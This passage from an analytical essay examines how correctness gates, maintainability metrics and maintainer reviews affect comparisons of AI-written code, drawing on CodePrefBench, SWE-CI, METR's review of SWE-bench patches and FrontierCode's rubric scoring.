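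*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* tested whether developers can identify the better of two programs, using pairs with a known answer. Its benchmark, CodePrefBench, includes the split pairs mentioned earlier and pairs that differ in efficiency or security. For efficiency, the researchers counted the processor instructions each program used. For security, they took code in which an automatic checker had found a vulnerability and paired it with a repaired version.

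Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Three were assigned to each pair, and the majority decided. A tie counted as half correct. The shares in the middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and number of ties.

| Known difference | Pairs | Chose the better program | Tie | Chose the worse program | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 70% | 11% | 20% | 74.9% |
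| Security | 207 | 23% | 74% | 3% | 59.7% |

The developers seldom preferred the failing program in a split pair. Their more common mistake was to call the pair a tie. The override rule would correct those ties, but the veto rule would not.

On security, most pairs tied because the developers didn't notice the vulnerability. A correctness gate would rarely help, since vulnerable code can pass ordinary unit tests.

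The developers' confidence was a poor guide to these failures, so an evaluator couldn't find the votes that need checking by asking people how sure they were. The developers reported "very high" confidence on 32% of correctness judgments, 11% of efficiency judgments and 19% of security judgments, and "high" confidence on all the rest.

To reach this accuracy, each developer spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair and about 9 minutes on an efficiency or security pair. Across the benchmark, the developers' combined time averaged 23.4 minutes per pair, which would cost $6.10 at California's minimum wage.

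If a panel this accurate judged the first worked example and its errors fell evenly on both models, the override rule would change A's win rate by only 2.1 points on the split pairs. Careful developers who are looking for bugs make few errors for a gate to correct.

Unlike ordinary voters, the developers in this study judged one property at a time, and they saw code from which the researchers had removed all comments. Some developers said they could check correctness by testing the code. The results show that developers can usually recognise working code if they make the effort, but not how much weight they would give correctness when choosing freely.

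In a smaller part of the study, the researchers had one model write several answers to each of 309 tasks and picked two per task that differed greatly. Three developers then freely chose which of the two they would use. Only 145 pairs had no conflict among the developers' preferences. The study doesn't report whether the preferred answers passed tests, so it can't show how often the developers chose failing code.

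In 2024, the benchmark's best AI judge of correctness, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 68.9%, far below the developers. The best AI scores on efficiency and security, 81.2% and 99.5%, were well above the developers' scores. These results are now mainly of historical interest because reasoning models have since done much better on other sets of split pairs.

### Correcting a vote or replacing its standard

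A correctness gate corrects a vote when the voter wanted working code and didn't notice the bug. An evaluator can check for this by showing the voter the failed test and asking again. If the voter switches, the gate's override matches what the voter wanted. But if the voter understands the failure and still prefers the failing program, the gate replaces the voter's standard with the evaluator's.

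The developers in CodePrefBench failed to pick the better program in about a quarter of correctness pairs, counting ties as misses, after several minutes of work. People who choose a completion in seconds probably miss more, so a gate would have more mistakes to correct. But the code they choose is also more likely to be unfinished, and unfinished code may be useful even if it fails. People who vote after running the code, as in BigCodeArena, should miss fewer obvious crashes.

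Voters can also apply a stricter standard than the gate. Suppose one program uses a loop as the user asked but has a bug, and the other works but doesn't use a loop. The second program wins under the override rule. A user who needed a loop might reject both, much as a project's maintainers may reject code that passes its tests.

An evaluator could also make the gate check whether programs follow the user's instructions, since the checks in SWE-IF also give a pass or fail. With five instructions in the prompt, the best model followed all of them on only 47% of the real-world tasks, before counting failed tests. Requiring both programs to follow every instruction would therefore discard more than half of the comparisons.

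## Comparisons restricted to code that passes

Several studies apply a correctness gate and then compare the quality of the code that passes. Most score that code with software tools instead of a judge. These studies show which differences remain among working programs, but they give only indirect evidence of how a person or an AI judge would vote.

### The same gate with opposite winners

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written code with human-written code on tasks the AI had solved. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project. The AI has to add what the project's developers added later, over an average of 233 days and 71 commits. It gets up to 20 rounds. In each round, one copy of the model studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another copy edits the code to meet them.

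On the solved tasks, 15 of the 20 models beat the developers' code on one quality measure, and all 20 lost to it on another. The first measure was the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for style violations and likely mistakes. The second was the maintainability index, which combines a program's size and complexity. Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, give formulas for both kinds of score:

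Pylint-based score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S)

Maintainability index = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171)

In the first formula, E, W, R and C are the numbers of errors, warnings, restructuring suggestions and style violations that Pylint finds, and S is the number of statements in the program. In the second, L is the number of lines and V is Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the operators and values in the code. G is cyclomatic complexity, which goes up by one with each decision point, such as an "if" or a loop.

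The two formulas treat length in opposite ways. Suppose a program has 20 statements and four style violations, for a Pylint-based score of 8. Adding 20 statements without violations raises the score to 9, because the formula divides the same four violations by twice as many statements. If the addition also doubles the program's lines and its Halstead volume, the maintainability index falls by almost 9 points. The longer version then scores better on the first measure and the shorter one on the second, although both pass the tests.

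Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that AI code is "superficially clean but intrinsically complex". The index is weak evidence that the code is intrinsically complex, because an extra decision point lowers it by only 0.13 points, while doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6. All 20 models also changed fewer lines than the developers did, which the researchers take as a sign that people use extra lines to improve structure. They may be right, but evaluators often calculate the index file by file, and a developer who splits one long file into two would then raise it without simplifying anything.

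Comments can affect the index even more than length does. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 LiveCodeBench programs by 73 models with Radon, whose version of the index adds up to 29 points for comments. On hard problems, programs by o3 averaged 66 lines and scored 71 on the index, while programs by DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 61 lines and scored 43. Most of that gap probably comes from the comment bonus, since o3 wrote about 11 lines of comments per program and DeepSeek wrote almost none.

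Most models in SWE-CI solved fewer than half of the tasks, so most of the comparisons with human code use fewer than 50 pairs. Each model's code was also compared with the developers' code only on the tasks that model solved, so the models' results can't be compared directly with one another. The researchers don't report whether the solved tasks were easier than the rest.

### Quality scores before and after a gate

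Wakamatsu and colleagues measured the effect of a gate directly, although on quality scores and not on votes. They had four models write Python code for 2,695 tasks from four benchmarks, then averaged each model's scores twice, once over all its programs and once over those that passed. These are the results on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the four:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Pylint-based score, all → passing | Maintainability index, all → passing |
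|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 26.7% | 3.98 → 3.62 | 60.9 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.0% | 4.37 → 3.60 | 60.2 → 66.9 |
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 3.46 → 3.64 | 55.0 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.6% | 2.13 → 2.53 | 54.4 → 55.6 |

On the Pylint-based score, the gate moves Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from first place to third and leaves almost no difference among the three smaller models. On the maintainability index, the order stays the same, but DeepSeek's lead over Qwen3.5 grows from 6.5 points to 14.1.

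That larger lead is probably a selection effect like the one in Rubin's medical example, because the weakest model passes mostly easy tasks. In the LiveCodeBench data from Huang and colleagues, o3's programs grew from 21 lines on easy problems to 66 on hard ones, and their maintainability index fell from 87 to 71. Qwen3.5 solves many of the hard problems, so its average includes long programs that are missing from DeepSeek's.

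Huang and colleagues warn of the opposite bias. Failing code may be unfinished, which makes it look short and simple, so including it in an average can make a weak model look better than it is. In the data from Wakamatsu and colleagues, task difficulty seems to matter more. Across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the maintainability index is higher for passing programs than for all programs. The Pylint-based score is lower for passing programs in 14 of the 16, possibly because they tend to be shorter, so the few violations that occur regardless of length, such as a missing description, weigh more heavily.

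Comparing the models only on tasks that all four solved would avoid the problem, but it would leave just 706 of the 2,695 tasks, or 26%. Those tasks are easier on average, since they include 63% of the tasks in HumanEval+, a set of short functions, but only 12% of those in LiveCodeBench.

For 57% of the tasks, at least two models wrote passing programs. On those tasks, the best and worst passing programs differed by an average of 2.8 points out of 10 on the Pylint-based score and 8.5 out of 100 on the maintainability index. Pass rates don't measure these differences. But choosing the best and worst of several programs tends to produce a gap even if no model is consistently better than another.

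*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) concludes that pass@k rankings carry no statistical information about quality, based on a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and a combined quality score across 340 C# programs by four models. This suggests that whether a program passes is a poor predictor of its style, but four models are too few to establish how correctness and quality rankings are related. The sample also includes failing programs, so the correlation doesn't show how quality would compare in pairs where both programs pass.

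### Did GitHub review only passing code?

Filtering is even riskier when the two sides don't attempt the same task under the same conditions. In 2024, GitHub published a randomized trial of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Of 202 experienced developers who submitted valid code for a web server, 104 had used Copilot and 98 had worked without AI. The company ran ten unit tests on each submission. Then 25 developers whose own code had passed all ten reviewed submissions without knowing which had been written with Copilot. They found one readability problem per 18.2 lines of Copilot users' code and one per 16.0 lines of the other group's.

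It isn't clear whether reviewers saw failing code. GitHub required reviewers to have passed, but doesn't say that the code they reviewed had to pass. GitHub's *Quality is key* (2025) states that reviewers saw all valid submissions. That conflicts with the original account, which reports 1,293 reviews in total and at least ten per submission, enough for at most 129 submissions.

An article on the German technology site heise, *AI assistants help developers to improve the quality of their code*, gives figures, which GitHub later corrected slightly, of 60.8% with Copilot and 39.2% without it for passing all ten tests. If those are pass rates, about 101 submissions passed, and the number of reviews would be consistent with reviewing only passing code. But the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so they may instead be each group's share of the passing submissions.

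The interpretation of the trial depends on whether reviewers saw only passing code. Each developer wrote one program, either with Copilot or without it, so no one passed the same task both ways. If Copilot helped weaker programmers pass, a review of only passing code would compare a broader group of Copilot users with a more select group who passed without it. This could make Copilot's effect on readability look smaller than it was. If reviewers also saw failing code, the trial had no correctness gate at this stage.

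### Newer models on tasks that both solve

In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) tested for selection effects more thoroughly. They had an older and a newer model from each of two companies attempt the 300 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The older models date from May 2025 and the newer ones from December 2025 and February 2026. They dropped every patch that failed, then compared the two models in each family on the tasks both had solved.

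| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 71 | 56 |
| Only the newer model solved | 62 | 77 |
| Only the older model solved | 37 | 23 |
| Neither solved | 130 | 144 |

Only about a quarter of the Claude pairs and a fifth of the DeepSeek pairs pass the filter, and all four models solved just 30 tasks. The researchers capped spending at $0.50 per task, which may have reduced the number of solutions.

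The researchers scored each patch with two code-analysis tools. CodeQL lists possible security, reliability and maintainability problems, and they counted how many each patch added or removed. CodeScene rates how easy code is to maintain, and they recorded the rating change in the worst affected file. The models barely differed after the filter. CodeQL gave the two patches the same result in 66 of the 71 Claude pairs and 52 of the 56 DeepSeek pairs, and no difference on either tool was statistically significant. Few of the common findings concerned security, so the study provides little evidence about it.

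If an evaluator called every pair of passing patches a tie, each newer model would have a win rate of 50% under the both-pass filter. Under the override rule, with ties when both patches fail, Opus 4.6 would have a win rate of 54.2% against Sonnet 4, and V3.2 would have a win rate of 59.0% against R1. The newer models solve more tasks, but there is no clear sign that they write better patches for the tasks the older models could already solve.

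The filter changed the result for running time. Over each model's full set of solved tasks, Opus 4.6's patches used an average of 10.2 seconds of processor time during the tests, and Sonnet 4's used 17.9. Opus 4.6's apparent advantage arose because the two models solved different sets of tasks. On the 71 shared tasks, its patches were typically slower, by a median of 0.05 seconds, or 0.7%, and used about 2% more memory.

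Sun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about CodeQL, which showed a small difference across the full sets of solved tasks (p = 0.039) that disappeared on the shared ones. The evidence here is weaker because only five of the Claude pairs and four of the DeepSeek pairs differed at all. Even if every one had favoured the same side, the result could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level. The difference may have come from the mix of tasks, or the filter may have left too few pairs to detect it.

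Of the 71 tasks that both Claude models solved, 57 came from the web framework Django, which supplies 127 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. Half of the tasks that only Opus 4.6 solved came from the mathematics library SymPy. The researchers found no significant difference between the shared tasks and the others in the size of the human-written fix, a rough guide to difficulty. The filter therefore changed the kind of code compared, but there is no clear evidence that it kept only the easy tasks.

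The choice of measure affected this comparison too. According to CodeQL, 50.5% of the human-written fixes made the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches. According to CodeScene, 19.6% of the human fixes did, which is within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%. The human fixes covered all 194 tasks that at least one model solved, so the sets of tasks don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain why the human fixes look so much worse than the models' patches under CodeQL and not under CodeScene.

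### Speed

Speed comparisons need a correctness gate more than most comparisons do, because a program that skips part of the work can finish early. In *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built the EvalPerf benchmark and compared each pair of models only on tasks both solved, so that differences in correctness would not affect the result.

EvalPerf runs each passing program on a demanding input and counts the instructions the processor executes, a count that varies much less than running time. It then compares this count with those of reference solutions ranging from slow to fast. A score of 80 means the program is at least as efficient as about 80% of the AI-written solutions Liu and colleagues collected.

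The usual alternative, an average speedup, can be badly misleading. In an example from the paper, model A's code takes twice as long as B's on 99 tasks and is 100 times faster on one. The average speedup is

(99 × 0.5 + 1 × 100) / 100 = 1.495

so A looks about 50% faster overall. In a pairwise comparison, A would win 1% of the tasks. A win rate has the opposite weakness, since it gives a hundredfold improvement no more credit than a trivial one.

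Larger models generally passed more tests, but their passing code was not reliably faster. In 12 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the larger one scored higher on efficiency in seven and lower by more than 1% in four. The largest drop was in StarCoder2, whose 7-billion-parameter version scored 6% below the 3-billion one. These are old models, so the finding is mainly useful as an early example of an efficiency difference that pass rates did not show.

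The benchmark favours easier tasks from the start. Liu and colleagues began with 563 candidate tasks, kept the 342 for which they had at least ten correct solutions, and then kept only the 121 on which those solutions differed enough in efficiency. Later default settings added another filter. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) reports that each model attempts a task 100 times, and the task counts for that model only if at least ten attempts pass. If a model passes a hard task in only five of its 100 attempts, its solutions to that task are not compared.

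### Credit for patches that only compile

An evaluator who wants to keep more pairs can use a looser gate. Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested four models from 2024 on 130 Java bugs and scored the maintainability and security of every patch that compiled, whether or not it passed its tests. They gave a patch that didn't compile 0 on both. The maintainability score was

exp(−0.15 × max(0, patch complexity − reference complexity))

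A patch gets a complexity score of 1 if it is no more complex than the official fix and 0.86 if it has one extra decision point. The security score works the same way, using warnings from an analysis tool. A patch that leaves the bug unchanged can therefore score 1 on both.

This rule gives failing code a lot of credit. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, fixed only 20 of the 130 bugs but had an average maintainability score of 0.856. Even if all 20 working patches got full marks, at least 82% of its maintainability credit came from patches that failed. The largest model of the same family fixed 52 bugs and scored 0.880. Nearly all of the patches compiled, so the gate hardly separated the models.

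Shah and Sharma then combined correctness, maintainability, security and the model's speed in a weighted sum, with three sets of weights. The table compares their results with an estimate for a strict gate, under which only passing patches can earn credit for maintainability and security. The estimate assumes that every passing patch gets full marks on both.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Equal weights, loose → strict | Correctness 50%, loose → strict | Correctness 20%, loose → strict |
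|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.4% | 0.72 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.8% | 0.65 → 0.35 | 0.54 → 0.34 | 0.68 → 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.0% | 0.61 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.62 → 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 32.3% | 0.73 → 0.44 | 0.59 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.45 |

With the loose gate and a 20% weight on correctness, the model that fixed the fewest bugs comes first. With the strict gate, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite leads clearly under all three sets of weights. Even if its passing patches had the lowest scores the published averages allow, it would still beat the smallest model under the 20% weighting.

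The strict gate doesn't reproduce the ranking by bugs fixed, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-14B comes first. That model is the slowest of the four, and speed has the same weight whichever gate applies. The smallest model is the fastest, so it still comes second in two of the three strict rankings. Speed isn't a property of the patch, so a gate on patches can't prevent a weighted sum from trading correctness for speed.

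A strict gate would also change which bugs the quality scores cover. The models fixed around 9% of the 90 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from real projects, so at least three quarters of all passing patches were for the 40 bugs in QuixBugs, a set of short algorithm exercises. The loose gate keeps the Defects4J bugs in the comparison, but mostly through patches that didn't fix them.

### Preferences between two failing programs

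Failing code can still differ in ways that matter to a programmer, as the earlier study of 49 professionals found for single attempts. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs. The method instructs a model to divide its program into functions, each with a written description. The model writes eight versions, a second model scores each one function by function, and the version with the highest average score becomes the answer.

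Three computer science researchers compared these modular programs with ordinary ones from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For 100 LiveCodeBench problems where both programs were correct, they chose the more readable one. For another 100 where both were wrong, they chose the one that would be easier to reuse and fix. They preferred the modular programs in both groups.

In one example, the task is to decide whether a short sequence of numbers appears in a longer one in at least two ways. The ordinary program does this in one long function, while the modular one has separate functions to find the earliest match, find the latest match and compare the two. If the search for the latest match had a bug, a programmer could correct that function and keep the rest. A gate that treats all failures alike does not account for this advantage.

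This would affect most pairs. On the 454 problems in the main test, the base model passed 16.9% and the modular method 19.6%, so both must have failed on between 64% and 80% of them. Under the override rule with ties, the modular method's win rate could not exceed about 60%, even if judges preferred its code in every pair where both programs passed. If judges decided the pairs where both failed, the win rate could be far higher.

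The human study is stronger evidence of a preference for modular code than of any claim about repair. Nobody fixed the failing programs, so the researchers' choices reflect how easy a repair looked. A program with tidy functions could still use the wrong algorithm and need a complete rewrite. The researchers also answered different questions about the two groups of problems, so the results can't show whether modularity matters more in working or broken code.

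The equal groups of 100 don't reflect how often each outcome occurs. At a pass rate of 16.9%, the base model would solve about 77 of the 454 test problems, too few to supply 100 on which both answers were correct. Some of those 100 probably came from the 601 problems that Zhang and colleagues used to train the scoring model, so its choices on them may have been unusually good.

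## Maintainers' standards applied to code that passes

Software tools can count the warnings in a working patch, but maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project's code. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed their tests. Three months later the company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that turns maintainers' standards into a written rubric. Both score one patch at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about pairwise win rates.

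### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from earlier runs of five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed and served as a separate check. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They knew that some patches were human-written but not which ones, although METR concedes that the maintainers might have recognised an old patch or guessed from the style.

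For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different patches, but never twice in the same batch. METR found no sign that this repetition made them stricter or more lenient.

Some of the conditions favoured the AI patches. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, because no one had told the models to write any. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. Instead, METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less likely to look for bugs.

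In the main results, METR counted every patch that failed its tests as rejected. This is a correctness gate on single patches, since a maintainer's approval counts only if the code passes.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treats this as the highest acceptance rate one could reasonably expect, so it divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

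After this adjustment, the models' average test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than their average score with maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If t is the average share of issues on which a model passes the tests and m is the average share on which maintainers also accept the patch, then

t − m = 34.9

t − m/0.68 = 24.2

These give a t of about 58% and an m of about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

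According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of passing patches, even after the adjustment. The averages suggest a slightly lower rejection rate of about 42%, since dividing 39% by 0.68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 58%. Without the adjustment, the rejection rate is about 61%.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjustment, because METR didn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 human patches, a 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%. If maintainers did recognise some of the human patches and approved them for that reason, the true baseline is lower and the adjusted gap is too large.

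Some rejected patches needed only small changes. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR used that level as the standard instead of acceptance, the unadjusted gap fell to 23.8 points, so about 59% of the passing AI patches reached that level. If every accepted patch also reached it, about a third of the rejected AI patches were close to ready, compared with about half of the rejected human patches.

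### Why maintainers rejected passing code

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs in their core function, some broke other code in the project, and some worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

A pass is false if the code has a core functional fault, because the tests accepted code that doesn't do its job. A pass is usually also false if the patch breaks other code. Better tests could in principle catch both problems. Poor style doesn't make a pass false, because the tests weren't meant to measure it.

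The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to functional faults. An evaluator who compares two passing patches therefore shouldn't tell the judge to assume that both are correct and compare only their style, because the judge could then prefer a neater patch that leaves the bug in place.

The models differed in how many of their patches passed and in what was wrong with the patches. METR compared the models partly by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do a task that the model is estimated to have a 50% chance of completing.

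| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last when maintainers judge the code. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The exact time horizons are uncertain, because most tasks in the benchmark take similar amounts of time and the estimates extend beyond the data. Even so, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed almost the same number of issues, and the test results did not show the difference in quality.

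Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more passing patches with functional faults. Claude Opus 4 passed nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but hardly any more of its patches were accepted. Its main advance was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed, with poor code quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

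### Acceptable patches that failed

METR counted failing patches as rejected, which assumes that the tests never reject code a maintainer would accept. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. For one issue (3.7%), they found a valid patch that the tests had rejected.

This is a small sample, and METR didn't choose it at random. The 95% interval for 1 in 27 extends to about 19%. But even if maintainers would have accepted 19% of all failing patches, the average acceptance rate would rise by only about 8 points, leaving an unadjusted gap of 27 points. Most of the tests' errors were passes for patches that maintainers would reject.

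The low rate may not hold on other benchmarks. Human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that would reject valid fixes.

### Trends and limits

METR also examined whether models improved more slowly by maintainers' standards than by test scores. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and METR calls this evidence weak.

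The gap in level is more robust. It appears in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. All five models used the same software for running agents, so some of GPT-5's weakness could come from that setup.

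The study includes no model from 2026. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of its four authors, has cautioned that gaps of this size can close fast given the pace of AI progress. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026. But the best models now pass nearly all of its tasks, so almost any remaining difference between them would have to be among passing patches, where METR found tests least informative.

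### From acceptance rates to win rates

If a pairwise test checks only whether patches pass, every pair is a tie unless exactly one patch passes. The earlier formula for the override rule then gives a model a win rate of one half plus half its lead in pass rate.

Claude Opus 4 passed 60 of METR's 95 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 51, so Claude Opus 4 would have a win rate of 54.7% on this test. If a patch also needed a maintainer's approval, the same formula would apply with acceptance rates in place of pass rates. Maintainers accepted nearly the same number of patches from both models, so the win rate would fall to about 50%.

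GPT-5 would narrowly beat Claude Opus 4 in a test that checks only whether code passes, with a win rate of 50.5%, but the maintainers' horizons suggest that Claude Opus 4 would win under their standard.

A maintainer's verdict on one pair is weak evidence, however, because the maintainer could easily accept one patch and reject the other by chance. If two patches are equally good and each independently has a 68% chance of acceptance, the maintainer would accept only one of them 44% of the time. For two passing AI patches that each have a 39% chance of acceptance, the figure is 48%.

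This kind of noise averages out over many pairs, but it shrinks the better model's lead. If maintainers accept 68% of truly mergeable patches and no others, a model that leads by 30 points in mergeable patches will lead by only about 20 in accepted ones, and its win rate will be 60% instead of 65%. Maintainers might be more consistent if they compared two patches side by side, as AI judges were in the experiments described earlier, but METR did not test this.

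### FrontierCode's zero rule

FrontierCode reduces the noise by fixing the standards in advance. For the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric for each task and divided its criteria into two kinds.

A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. Blockers include correct behaviour, but they can also cover performance or changes to unrelated files. A non-blocker is a sign of quality, such as readability, that wouldn't necessarily hold up a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

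Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives the range for version 2.0, in which a patch that meets every blocker scores between 70% and 100%. An invented rubric with that range might have seven blockers and three non-blockers, worth 10 points each. Suppose two models, P and Q, attempt two tasks:

| Patch | Blockers met | Non-blockers met | Without the zero rule | With the zero rule |
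|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, task 1 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 100 | 100 |
| P, task 2 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 90 | 0 |
| Q, task 1 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 80 | 80 |
| Q, task 2 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70 | 70 |
| P's average | | | 95 | 50 |
| Q's average | | | 75 | 75 |

Without the zero rule, P leads by 20 points. With the rule, Q leads by 25, because P's polish on the second task doesn't make up for one missed blocker. If the higher score wins each task, the rule lowers P's win rate from 100% to 50%. That is a draw, even though Q has the higher average, because the win rate doesn't measure the size of each win.

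In practice, blockers determine most of a model's score. In a post about Claude Sonnet 5, Cognition reported a score of 53.8% on all 150 tasks and a pass rate (the share of attempts that met every blocker) of 57.6%. If both figures come from the same runs, passing attempts averaged about 93% of the available credit. Meeting every non-blocker on those attempts would have added less than 4 points to the score, while meeting every blocker on the others could have added up to 42.

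FrontierCode therefore measures quality mainly by requiring patches to meet some quality standards in order to pass. Two patches that meet all the blockers will usually get similar scores, so it is hard to tell from the scores which one a maintainer would prefer.

### A style rule inside the gate

For example, in one published task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, the model must write a new function, LOG_WARNING, and use it wherever the project prints a warning. The function must print to standard error, the output channel for messages about problems. It must also add the prefix "warning:" and work whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

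Some warnings run over several lines. This simplified example, with invented messages, shows two ways to write one:

```cpp
// Meets the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Check the result before you publish it.\n";

// Fails the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Check the result before you publish it.\n";
```

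In C++, `std::cerr` writes directly to standard error. A blocker requires this form, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used another that prints the same text in the same place. Its patches therefore scored zero, although a test of the program's output would pass both versions.

The maintainer has a sensible reason for the rule. If someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first version would send the whole message there, while the second would send one line to the file and leave the rest on the screen. Lu and colleagues treat the second version as a design flaw that has no effect yet.

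A zero is harsh for that flaw, since a reviewer could ask for the change in one sentence and the model could make it in seconds. But the task required all warnings to go through the new function, so the patch arguably fails to follow instructions. The instructions are less clear on whether the later lines of a message count as separate warnings, since only the first line carries the prefix.

An evaluator could also check this point of style by testing behaviour. A test could change LOG_WARNING to write to a file, run the program, and check that the whole message arrives there. The second version would fail that test, and nobody would have to judge whether the code is idiomatic.

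If the override rule is based on ordinary tests, both versions pass and the judge decides between them. If the gate includes the blocker, the first version wins automatically. If the rival patch used the first form but printed warnings only when the user asked for detailed output, it would break an explicit requirement. Both patches would still score zero, so the gate would not distinguish between them, even though most maintainers would consider the difference important.

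### Tests that fit themselves to the patch

FrontierCode's graders use several methods besides ordinary unit tests. Commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. Automated checks limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may add, and an AI model grades criteria such as readability. Tests written by the model being evaluated must also fail on the original, unfixed code. A test that always fails would meet that requirement too, so the check is convincing only if the same tests pass on the finished patch.

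For open-ended tasks, Cognition built a tool that adapts the tests to each solution. For example, if a reference test calls a function named `load_settings` but the patch names it `read_settings`, an ordinary test would crash and reject working code. The tool has an AI model change the test, or sometimes the patch's code, so that the names match, and then runs the test. Mismatched names also made the tests too strict in Fetanat's study.

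Having an AI model adapt the tests should reduce false fails, but the gate then depends on the model to judge which mismatches are superficial. A different function name usually is, while a function that returns minutes instead of seconds usually isn't. If the model adapts the test to accept the wrong unit, code with a real bug passes. An evaluator can check for this by running each adapted test on a version of the code with a known bug.

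Task authors also try to break their own rubrics. They write a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and see whether it passes, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and see whether it fails. They must also produce four solutions with scores spread across the 0–100% range. A Cognition researcher reviews every task before it enters the benchmark.

Lu and colleagues say that this process cut errors by 81%, but they describe the figure in two ways. In one place, they say the rate of false passes is 81% lower than in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks. Elsewhere, they say there are 81% fewer misclassifications, which include both false passes and false fails, than in other leading benchmarks. The difference matters because a reduction in false passes could come with more false fails.

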